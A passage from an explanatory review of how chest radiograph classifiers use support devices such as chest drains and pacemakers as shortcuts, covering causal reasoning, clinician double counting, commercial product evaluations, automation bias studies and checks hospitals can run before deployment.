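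Rueckel and colleagues also measured the width of the gap between lung and chest wall, which addresses much of the objection that untreated cases are harder to see because they are smaller. The gap was under 1 cm in 40% of the patients with a drain and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32%, respectively. The two groups were about equally difficult by this measure, so the drain is a more likely cause of the first prototype's performance gap. When the team compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with controls who had a drain, Algorithm 1 did no better than chance.

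It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the outlines. The developers also trained Algorithm 2 on images from many more hospitals, including the one in Munich, and dropped the pneumothorax images whose labels came only from written reports. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its pneumothorax images, but it did worse overall than CheXNet, an older classifier trained without outlines. A fair test would be to train Algorithm 2 on the same images with and without the outlines.

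Stricter use of outlines has given disappointing results. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) examined methods that penalize a network for using anything outside the abnormal area. These methods did no better than standard training on images from new sources, apparently because the surroundings also contain useful evidence. Wider masks that covered all the relevant regions helped, but the networks also needed more training data to beat standard training. The Munich prototypes were less restricted, since they had to find the lung edge but could still use the rest of the image.

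### What a developer has to supply

No study has run these methods on the same images, so their results cannot be ranked. They can be compared by what they require.

| Method | Device labels for training | Outlines of the disease | Images that contradict the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a drain direction (Fel and colleagues) | 600 images | None | 300 of the 600 |
| The same, with a language model | Only to balance the 600 images | None | 300 of the 600 |
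| Weights and MMD penalty (Makar and colleagues) | Every image | None | Some of each kind |
| SpurCon (Nadir and colleagues) | A few examples | None | Some of each kind |
| Layer distillation | Enough to select the teacher's images | None | None in the student's set |
| Training with outlines (Rueckel and colleagues) | None | Every pneumothorax image for Algorithm 2 | Not required, but present |

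For a developer with a large archive and a reasonable device detector, weighting the images is the obvious first step. It is simple and accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the one comparison on real devices that measured it separately. The penalty on a direction is more useful when counterexamples are too rare to weight, since a few hundred are enough to calculate the direction. Outlines take the most expert time, but they are the only option in the table that works without the developer suspecting a particular shortcut. Rueckel and colleagues hope that outlines will protect against shortcuts nobody has noticed, though they tested only drains.

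Device labels are harder to avoid when choosing settings. A developer who chooses a penalty's strength by average accuracy on biased validation images will tend to choose a weak one, because the shortcut raises accuracy on those images. Fel and colleagues chose their penalty's strength using 100 patients with drain labels, and the distillation experiments on CheXpert used validation images in which the marks were equally common in both classes. The distillation team also tried a biased validation set, using simulated brain scans in which a subtle distortion accompanied the disease. The student network still relied on the distortion much less than a network with standard training did, but more than a network trained on scans without it.

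## When a device is legitimate evidence

The training methods in the previous section all assume that a classifier should ignore devices, but researchers disagree about this. Patients with pacemakers may well be more likely than others to have heart failure, and a doctor who notices a pacemaker will consider it. A classifier that ignores it could give a less accurate probability of heart failure.

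### The case for ignoring devices and the case for using them

Much of the research on shortcuts treats devices as irrelevant to the diagnosis. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) name chest tubes as spurious features that models use instead of identifying the disease, in *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence*. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, contrasts chest drains with clinically meaningful signs. Sourget and colleagues found that a pacemaker had raised a cardiomegaly score, and they called the pacemaker a shortcut because pacemakers and cardiomegaly may be correlated but have "no causal link".

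Heart disease can both enlarge the heart and disturb its rhythm, so a pacemaker may be evidence of an enlarged heart even if neither causes the other. The better reasons for ignoring devices are practical. Doctors usually want a classifier to report what the heart and lungs look like, and they can see a tube or pacemaker for themselves. A classifier that relies on devices may also miss disease in patients who have not been treated.

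The case for using devices as evidence rests on the fact that some associations hold almost everywhere. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour and her co-authors note that learning such an association may improve a model, and give the example of older adults, who are generally at greater risk of pneumonia. They treat the link between pacemakers and heart failure differently, as one that a hospital's protocols might create. But if pacemaker patients have more heart failure at every hospital, learning that link may also improve a model.

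Radiologists also use information from outside the lungs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of a white area on a radiograph that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and having no cough makes cancer more likely.

An experiment with 227 radiologists and the records of 324 Stanford patients tested the value of clinical history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. Every radiologist saw the X-ray, sometimes with the history, sometimes with an AI model's probabilities, and sometimes with both. Five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. On average, the radiologists' probabilities were about 0.22 away from the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, and the history reduced this distance by 4.0%, or roughly 0.01.

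This is a small gain, and it may overstate the benefit because the five specialists had read the same history. Readers who share information can agree more without being more accurate. The experiment also provides little evidence about devices, since the radiologists could see them with or without the history.

Some researchers think that whether a device is legitimate evidence depends on how people will use the model. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam argue in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (2022) that the same feature can be a shortcut in one setting and useful evidence in another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about exam questions with medical images in *MedQA-MM* (2026). A chest tube may be what one question asks about but give away the answer to another.

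A device's value as evidence also depends on whether the model is predicting a finding or a diagnosis. Cardiomegaly is a finding, so a pacemaker should hardly change its probability if the outline of the heart is clear. Doctors diagnose heart failure partly from symptoms, history and blood tests, so a pacemaker can add information even when the image is perfect.

### Causal graphs for devices and findings

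A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. A chain of arrows that produces a statistical association is called an open path. Bellamy and colleagues use these paths to sort the features of an image into three kinds:

- A non-shortcut feature is connected to the diagnosis only by open paths that stay the same between training and use.
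- A shortcut feature is connected to it by at least one open path that does not stay the same.
- An irrelevant feature has no open path to the diagnosis in the training data.

One example of a shortcut is a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. The watermark predicts COVID-19 if that hospital treats more COVID-19 patients than others do, but it is of little use at a hospital with a different watermark.

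By this definition, the direction of the causal arrows does not determine whether a feature is a shortcut. Devices fit all three causal structures that the paper illustrates.

| Causal graph | Example | A change that weakens the association |
|---|---|---|
| Severity → device, and severity → finding | ECG leads and effusion | The ward starts monitoring every patient |
| Finding → treatment | Pneumothorax and chest drain | The model reads images taken before treatment |
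| Device → finding | Central line and pneumothorax | Staff puncture the pleura less often |

An invented example shows how the first association can change. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Of these, 90% have ECG leads and 60% have an effusion. Of the other patients, 20% have leads and 10% have an effusion. Within each group, leads and effusions are unrelated. Overall, 51% of patients with leads have an effusion, compared with 16% of those without. If the hospital then puts leads on everyone, only 35% of patients with leads will have an effusion. Effusions are as common as before, but a model that learned to give patients with leads a 51% probability of effusion will now overestimate it.

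Treatment follows diagnosis, so a model that responds to a drain is partly repeating a diagnosis the doctor has already made. That is of no use to a doctor who wants the model to help make the diagnosis in the first place.

Comparing hospitals might not reveal this problem. If doctors everywhere drain large pneumothoraces, the association between drain and pneumothorax may be stable across hospitals, yet it does not hold for a patient who has just arrived with an untreated pneumothorax. Bellamy and colleagues do not discuss the timing of treatment, but their definition can cover it if a developer treats "patients before treatment" as a separate setting, in which pneumothorax has not yet led to a drain.

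A device that can cause a finding is a good reason to look more closely for that finding. Inserting a central line can cause a pneumothorax, so a slightly higher pneumothorax score just after insertion is reasonable. But most of the risk comes at insertion, and a single radiograph does not show whether the line went in an hour or a week ago. A model that raises the score equally for every central line would overestimate the risk for patients who have had one for some time.

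The way hospitals decide whom to X-ray can also create an association between a device and a disease. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 patients have a new central line and 10% have an effusion, and that the two are unrelated. Doctors X-ray only the patients who have a new line, an effusion or both. The archive then contains 190 patients. Only 10 of the 100 with a line have an effusion, while all 90 without a line have one. A model trained on this archive would learn that a line is strong evidence against an effusion, although the two are unrelated among the hospital's patients as a whole. The decision to take an image is a collider, meaning a variable affected by two others, and selecting patients by a collider can create an association between its causes.

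Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that the definition lacks a measure of how much a path may change before it counts as different. Hospitals differ at least slightly in which patients they monitor and how they treat them, so on a strict reading almost every device would be a shortcut.

Their proposed remedy, removing shortcut features before training, is also harder to apply to devices. A developer can crop a watermark out of the corner of an image, but cropping out a drain that lies across the lung would remove part of the lung too.

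### Counting the same pacemaker twice

Even a stable association can mislead if a clinician and a model both use it. Suppose heart failure has a prior probability of 10% in a group of patients, or odds of 1 to 9, and a pacemaker triples the odds. A clinician who sees the pacemaker should revise the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

She then looks at the score from a model that has learned to recognize only the pacemaker. The model also gives 25%, which is correct for a patient about whom nothing else is known. If she treats the score as new evidence, she counts the pacemaker twice, tripling her odds again to 9 to 9 and arriving at 50%.

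The same can happen with a model that also uses heart size. Suppose heart size multiplies the odds by another 4, independently of the pacemaker. The next table shows the clinician's final probability if she relies on the model to assess heart size and treats its score as separate evidence.

| Who takes the pacemaker into account | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/9 × 4 | 31% |
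| Only the clinician | 1/9 × 3 × 4 | 57% |
| Only the model | 1/9 × 12 | 57% |
| Both | 1/9 × 3 × 12 | 80% |

The correct probability is 57%, and the clinician reaches it if either the model or the clinician, but not both, uses the pacemaker as evidence. This partly answers the objection that ignoring devices wastes information, because a clinician who sees the pacemaker and knows what it implies can account for it. But if the model works alone, ignoring the pacemaker leaves the estimate at 31%.

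The clinician could easily avoid the error if she knew what the score already included, but a single number does not show her that. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists do make this kind of mistake. They compared several mathematical models of how radiologists changed their probabilities after seeing the AI's. The best-fitting model assumed that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

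The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 where full weight would be 1. With that weight, the clinician in the first example would multiply her odds by 3^0.26, or about 1.33, and end at 31% instead of 50%. Underweighting would limit the harm from double counting, but it also means radiologists make too little use of what the AI can add.

The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions, although the AI alone did better than 78% of them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when it was unsure. The experiment did not examine devices, so nobody has shown directly that radiologists count a pacemaker twice, once from the image and again through the AI's prediction. But devices are likely to be counted twice because they are conspicuous to both the radiologist and the model.

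Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would usually do better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help. The argument for using devices as evidence is stronger when the AI reads alone, because nobody will add that information later.

### Supplying the context separately

A developer could instead give the model the patient's history as text, so it doesn't have to infer that history from devices. Sourget and colleagues suggest that image models may rely on shortcuts such as pacemakers because they lack context, and that combining several types of data might help, though the extra data could bring new shortcuts. Listing the pacemaker as a separate entry would also let a clinician delete that entry and see how the score changes.

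The evidence so far gives reason for caution. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR as normal or abnormal from an image and a text. Replacing the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.18, while replacing the image instead lowered it only to 0.82. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

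GPT-5 also scored 0.83 from the text alone, so the text evidently contained most of the answer, and relying on it worked well until the researchers made it wrong. The result shows that supplying context as text will not by itself make a model analyze the radiograph more carefully. Because the text was so informative, however, the result does not show that a brief note about a pacemaker would outweigh the image.

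Irrelevant history hurt the strongest models tested less. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84 and that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, from 0.79 to 0.66.

### Device cues in exam questions

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to judge devices case by case, using six collections of exam-style multiple-choice questions with medical images. They screened 1,347 candidate cases for devices and other traces of treatment, including implants, tubes, metal coils and surgical instruments. Their instructions for a language model defined three outcomes.

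| Judgment | Criterion | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shortcut | The device identifies or strongly favors the correct option without the intended reasoning | 9 |
| Borderline | The device is an unintended clue that meaningfully narrows the options | 48 |
| No shortcut | The device is intended evidence or does not give away the answer | 1,290 |

Under these rules, a device is not a shortcut when the question asks which device the image shows. A visible device can become one if only one answer option describes a treated patient. Whether it is a shortcut therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the image, and choosing better wrong options could remove the problem.

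For confirmed cases where the device is not part of what the question is meant to test, Wang and colleagues recommend dropping the question instead of editing the image. Erasing a tube or an implant can alter the medical content or leave artifacts, a problem researchers also had when erasing pacemakers from radiographs. Wang's team removed the confirmed cases from its own benchmark of 1,000 questions.

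The low count, less than 1% confirmed, does not show that devices rarely mislead radiograph classifiers. It comes from exam questions that covered many types of image and included answer options and often a written history, whereas a classifier learns from thousands of images in which devices and findings occur together. The team also did not test whether models answered differently without the device, and its medical experts checked samples of other edits but not the device judgments.

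The advice to exclude such cases is also hard to apply to chest radiographs. An exam still has plenty of questions after a few are dropped, but excluding every image with a device would remove nearly all intensive care patients from the test set.

### Tests for fair context

Most existing tests measure whether a classifier depends on a device. *RoentMod* sorts them into heatmaps, direct tests of a suspected shortcut, and edited images. None can determine whether the dependence is justified, because a classifier that properly uses a pacemaker should also change its score when someone erases the pacemaker. Four further checks can help answer that question.

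The simplest test of whether a device is legitimate evidence is whether it would already be there when the doctor consults the model. For a drain and a new pneumothorax, the relevant test image is the last one taken before the drain went in. If the archive records insertion times, the evaluator can measure sensitivity on those images alone.

Next, the evaluator can compare the odds of disease in patients with and without the device at different hospitals, on different wards and in different years. If the odds of heart failure are roughly three times as high in patients with pacemakers in every setting, a model can reasonably use the pacemaker as evidence. If the odds ratio is 3 at one hospital and 1 at another, a model trained at the first will score patients with pacemakers too high at the second.

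A calibration check tests the model itself. Among patients with a score of 50%, about half of those with the device and about half of those without it should have the disease. The check must use data from a new hospital or a later period, because even a pure shortcut can be well calibrated on the archive the model learned from. In the invented ECG example, a model that recognized only leads would be perfectly calibrated until the hospital began to monitor everyone.

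The last check is whether the score adds anything to what the doctor already knows. The evaluator fits a simple formula that predicts the disease from the patient's history and a list of visible devices, then adds the model's score and sees whether the predictions improve. A model that recognized only pacemakers would add nothing. A model could pass this check and still lead doctors to count a device twice, so the evaluator should also test doctors with and without the score.

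Makar and colleagues use a stricter standard, risk invariance, which requires a classifier's average loss to stay the same however often the shortcut accompanies the disease. An evaluator can approximate this test by giving the groups different weights. With the group accuracies from the CheXpert effusion experiment, the classifier with standard training would detect 91% of effusions if nine in ten patients with effusions had a device, but 77% if one in ten did.

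That classifier fails the test, but this does not prove that it used a shortcut. The test is based on the assumption that the disease looks the same in patients with and without the device, but effusions may be larger in patients with devices. A classifier that justifiably uses a stable association would also fail. Requiring risk invariance is therefore sensible when nobody can predict how the association will change, but unnecessarily strict when the association is known to be stable.

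The checks lead to different answers for different devices and tasks.

| Device and task | Is the device there before the decision? | What decides whether the model should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, detecting a new pneumothorax | No | It should not, because the drain follows the diagnosis |
| Chest drain, finding past pneumothorax patients in an archive | Yes | How often doctors inserted drains for fluid instead of air |
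| New central line, checking for a pneumothorax after insertion | Yes | How often insertion causes a pneumothorax at that hospital |
| ECG leads, detecting an effusion | Usually | Whether the ward monitors only its sicker patients |
| Pacemaker, diagnosing heart failure on admission | Usually | Whether the association is stable, and whether the doctor also counts it |

A developer could report two probabilities, one that takes the pacemaker into account and one that does not, and let the doctor choose which to use. A doctor who has already considered the pacemaker would combine her own estimate with the second.

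## Consequences for patients who have not been treated

People who come to an emergency department, clinic or screening program usually have no tubes or lines, although some have an old pacemaker or sternal wires. Many inpatients also have no devices on the day they fall ill. For these patients, a radiograph may be the first evidence of a disease, and a correct reading changes what the doctor does next. A classifier that relies on devices therefore tends to do worst where its answer would be most useful.

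Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that pneumothorax can kill an untreated patient but is usually benign after treatment. In their audit, 90% of the classifier's positive results were correct for patients with drains, compared with 60% for patients without. Some of that difference would arise without any shortcut, because pneumothorax is rarer in patients without drains and false alarms therefore make up more of their positive results.

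Emergency departments often miss a subtle pneumothorax, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026). A missed pneumothorax can quickly become a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung. Yet relatively few tests of pneumothorax software use emergency images, a gap that Francesco Rizzetto of the University of Milan criticizes in Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets*.

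### From the ward to the clinic

The CheXpert effusion experiment gives a rough idea of how much the setting could matter. With standard training, the classifier that Fathi and colleagues tested detected 92.7% of effusions in patients with a device and 75.2% in patients without one. If a share *p* of effusion patients have a device, its overall sensitivity is

0.927*p* + 0.752(1 − *p*)

| Effusion patients with a device | Overall sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 effusions |
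|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | About 90 |
| 50% | 84% | About 160 |
| 5% | 76% | About 239 |

The mix in the first row is close to that of the team's own test set, and the mix in the last row could be that of a clinic. A hospital that bought the classifier for its 91% sensitivity and used it in such a clinic would miss more than twice as many effusions as it expected.

Effusions are rarer in a clinic, so the classifier could still miss fewer effusions there in total. Suppose 40% of patients on an intensive care ward and 2% of clinic patients have an effusion. Per 1,000 patients, the classifier would miss about 36 effusions on the ward and 5 in the clinic.

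This arithmetic assumes the sensitivity in each group stays the same in the new setting. The sensitivity for patients without a device was measured in only 138 patients, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. The 239 misses could therefore be from about 170 to 310. Devices and effusions were also more strongly associated in the experiment's training set than in the full archive, which may have widened the gap in sensitivity.

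The effusions may also differ in size. Someone who comes to an emergency department with breathlessness may have a large effusion, while screening would find more small ones. The hypothetical classifier from the CheXpert section, which ignored devices and detected 97% of large effusions and 60% of small ones, would miss 141 per 1,000 effusions if 70% were large and 326 if 20% were. The 239 misses therefore show the effect of changing the share of patients with devices if nothing else changed, and are a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

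### A commercial product with and without drains

Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed evidence from a commercial product in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*. They tested a program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for triage, which means helping to decide which images a radiologist reads first. The vendor, Annalise-AI, funded the study and employed some of the authors.

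The test used 985 radiographs from four US hospitals, 435 of them with a pneumothorax. Chest radiologists agreed on whether each image showed a pneumothorax and recorded what else it showed. The table gives the product's results at its standard threshold.

| Visible in the image | Sensitivity with it | Sensitivity without it | False positive rate with it | False positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
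| Chest drain | 98.6% | 92.1% | 53.2% | 3.8% |
| Air under the skin | 99.1% | 92.5% | 58.3% | 4.5% |
| Signs of chest surgery, such as wires | 93.6% | 94.5% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Other lines, tubes or devices | 95.3% | 93.7% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

Only 47 of the 550 patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, but they accounted for 25 of the 44 false alarms. Other devices made much less difference, and some of their effect may come from patients who also had a drain.

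A classifier that raised its pneumothorax score whenever it detected a drain would produce this combination of higher sensitivity and more false alarms. Seah and colleagues' AUROC figures for the vendor's technology could not rule out such a bonus. But the bonus alone would not explain why the AUROC was lower among patients with drains (0.931) than among those without (0.982). Something else must have made pneumothorax harder to distinguish in patients with drains.

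Hillis and colleagues suggest that the program may be responding to a pneumothorax that has resolved. Chest tubes can also look like the edge of a collapsed lung. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists them among the common sources of false alarms, along with skin folds and rib edges.

Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. The study's radiologists saw only the radiograph, without the patient's history or CT scans, and they found fewer pneumothoraces than the original reports had. By the team's counts, the test treated at least 50 images as negative even though the original report listed a pneumothorax. If many of those patients had drains, the actual false positive rate in that group would be lower than 53%.

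The difference in sensitivity looks larger after accounting for tension pneumothorax, which was more common among patients without drains (107 of 291) than among those with them (21 of 144). The program detected a pneumothorax in every tension case. Among the remaining patients with a pneumothorax, it missed 2 of 123 with a drain (about 2%) and 23 of 184 without one (about 13%).

Size may explain much of that difference. The program missed 13% of pneumothoraces under 2 cm and 1% of larger ones, and doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain. The study did not report results by size and drain combined. Even so, a buyer who saw only the overall sensitivity of 94.3% would expect the program to miss about 6% of pneumothoraces, which is half the miss rate for untreated patients without a tension pneumothorax.

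Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that Hillis and colleagues compare the program to a human reader who uses such associated signs to catch more cases but also raises more false alarms. The comparison is reasonable for a reader who knows nothing about the patient, but a radiologist at the hospital can usually look up when and why a doctor inserted the drain.

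### Less systematic reports from practice

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) describes cases from a Welsh hospital service in which commercial software looked for signs of lung cancer. It reports that ECG leads, sternal wires and nipple markers did not mislead the software. This is reassuring about one kind of error, mistaking a piece of metal for a nodule. It is little evidence about shortcuts, because the authors chose the cases for teaching and did not compare scores with and without devices.

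In one of their examples, the software wrongly flagged an effusion, consolidation and atelectasis in a patient with normal lungs, and one of the images shows monitoring tabs on the chest. The authors attribute the error to underexposure, which can make the lung bases look white. They may well be right, but a classifier that associated monitoring equipment with effusion and atelectasis could make the same mistake.

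In another case, software reported a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung of an 81-year-old man who had just received a pacemaker on the left. His doctors disagreed but ordered more imaging to be safe, and found no pneumothorax. The company RT Medical recounts the case on its website and says Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues published it in the journal *Emergency Radiology*.

Inserting a pacemaker causes a pneumothorax in roughly 1% to 2% of patients, on the side where the doctor punctures the vein. A doctor who knew about the procedure would therefore have looked most closely at the left lung, but the software analyzed only the image. The case shows that a false alarm can have consequences even when the doctors recognize it as probably wrong. It does not show that the pacemaker triggered the alarm, since a skin fold or the edge of the shoulder blade could have done so.

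### When the drain outlasts the disease

The invented four-group model from the first section, again with a threshold of 0.55, shows how a classifier with a device bonus would score one patient throughout an illness.

| Stage | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New pneumothorax, no drain yet | 0.5 | Missed |
| Drain in, lung still collapsed | 0.9 | Correct alarm |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in | 0.6 | False alarm |
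| Drain out, lung still expanded | 0.2 | Correctly cleared |
| Pneumothorax returns | 0.5 | Missed |

The classifier's score rises when treatment starts, so a doctor following it from day to day might think the patient was getting worse. The false alarm comes when the doctor is deciding whether to remove the drain, and could lead to another scan or an extra day with the drain in place. The next radiograph after removal checks whether the pneumothorax has come back, but the drain that the classifier relied on is no longer in the image.

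False alarms also affect other patients when software sets the reading order. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes a product built into a mobile X-ray machine that marks suspected pneumothoraces in the hospital's image archive, so that a radiologist can read those images first.

Suppose a hospital's worklist has 1,000 images, 100 of them with a drain. Of the patients with drains, 40 still have a pneumothorax and 60 do not. Among the other 900 patients, 10 have a new pneumothorax. With the rates that Hillis and colleagues measured, the software would flag about 114 images:

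- 39 of patients with a drain and a pneumothorax
- 32 of patients with a drain and no pneumothorax
- 9 of patients with a new, untreated pneumothorax
- 34 of patients with neither

Only 9 of the 114 flagged images would be new cases, while 71 would belong to patients who already had a drain. Radiologists would reach the one new pneumothorax that the software missed only after reading all the flagged images. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) warn in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* that too many false positives cause alert fatigue, in which radiologists begin to ignore the software.

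The hospital could not solve this by moving every flagged image with a drain to the back of the list, because a drain can block or slip out of place. In Hillis and colleagues' test, 21 patients had both a drain and signs of tension pneumothorax, and they needed attention as urgently as anyone.

Triage software can still speed up reading. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in 'real-world' setting* reports that the median reporting time for confirmed pneumothorax was 100 minutes with the software and 186 without it. In intensive care, the times were 104 and 260 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays*. In both reports, the software's sensitivity was about 60% overall and 89% for larger or clinically actionable cases. The median for all confirmed cases can fall mainly because radiologists read the images of already treated patients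 sooner. Reporting times for patients without a drain, measured separately, would show whether untreated patients benefit.

### Clinicians shown biased predictions

A classifier's errors matter less if doctors usually notice and ignore them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a radiograph, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause.

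The first two cases came without AI predictions and provided a baseline. In the next six, participants saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. The team randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heatmaps with the predictions.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
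| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), even though they should have been easy to recognize as wrong. In an example from Michigan Medicine, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the heatmap highlighted the patient's bones. The team had trained the model to recognize age and presented its output as a pneumonia prediction.

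The study's registration record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the biases, none of which involved a device. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. A third always predicted COPD when the team had applied a filter to the image. A pacemaker might mislead clinicians more than these biases did, because it is a plausible sign of heart disease and clinicians may already have counted it as evidence.

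All three models reported disease too often, and The Hospitalist notes that clinicians' accuracy fell mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false alarms in patients with devices than about missed disease in patients without them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) also covered missed disease in a follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, which asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for similar patients. The table gives the results for predictions that were wrong or that the system had otherwise marked as potentially harmful.

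| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments they left out | Unneeded treatments they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

If a hospital hides predictions for groups in which a classifier is unreliable, such as patients without devices, clinicians may omit treatments that those patients need. When the system withheld a prediction (last row), clinicians omitted needed treatments as often as when they saw a wrong prediction, although they gave unneeded ones about as often as without AI. They may have taken the system's message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though each of them had confirmed that it was not. Omitted treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but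 the study was too small to test that difference properly.

### Whether anyone has shown harm to patients

No published study appears to have traced patient harm to a classifier's dependence on devices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say harm could occur if regulators approved a model based on its overall results. Hillis and colleagues tested stored images outside clinical practice and call for further research on patient outcomes. Both experiments by Jabbour and colleagues used written cases.

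Harm of this kind would be difficult to detect. When software misses an untreated pneumothorax, the record may show only that the radiologist read the image late or also missed the pneumothorax. To establish the cause, researchers would need to know the software's score, when the radiologist read the image, and what happened to the patient. They would also need evidence that the score would have been higher with a device in the image. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the software's dependence on devices is harmless.

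### Checks a hospital can run before use

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, recommends asking whether a tool's developers studied similar patients in a similar care setting, and what the results were for subgroups. A hospital can also test how support devices affect the tool's results, using its own stored images, before any doctor sees the output.

1. **Count the devices.** Staff take a random sample of images from each place where the hospital plans to use the software and record how many diseased and healthy patients have each type of device. If the vendor has published sensitivities for the four groups, the hospital can then repeat the effusion arithmetic with its own shares.
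2. **Test the patients who matter most.** For pneumothorax, these are patients without a drain, including inpatients imaged before treatment. The developers of *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out all images with drains for this reason. That protects the measured sensitivity, but it cannot reveal false alarms in treated patients.
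3. **Test recovered patients separately.** Images with a drain and a fully expanded lung show how often the software will raise an alarm during follow-up. A CT scan from the same day, where one exists, can settle doubtful cases.
4. **Look through the errors.** A radiologist reviews missed cases and false alarms for anything they have in common. A clustering program can help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images in their audit, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in one with few.
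5. **Set the threshold for the setting.** If the product allows it, the hospital chooses a separate threshold for each place where it will use the software.

The second check needs more cases than a small hospital may have. Measuring a sensitivity of about 75% to within 5 points takes roughly 290 diseased patients without a device. If 2% of clinic patients have an effusion, finding that many takes about 14,400 consecutive images. Searching old reports for effusions is much faster, but it leaves out those the radiologists missed, so the software may look better than it is. A radiologist could reread a sample of the images reported as normal to estimate how many effusions were missed.

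RT Medical recommends two further measures that take little effort. Doctors who order a radiograph after a procedure should state the procedure and the side it was done on. That information would have helped anyone judging the alarm in the pacemaker case. Radiologists should also have a simple way to record disagreements with the software. If each entry also noted the visible devices, the hospital could see after a few months whether the disagreements were concentrated among patients with drains or among those without.
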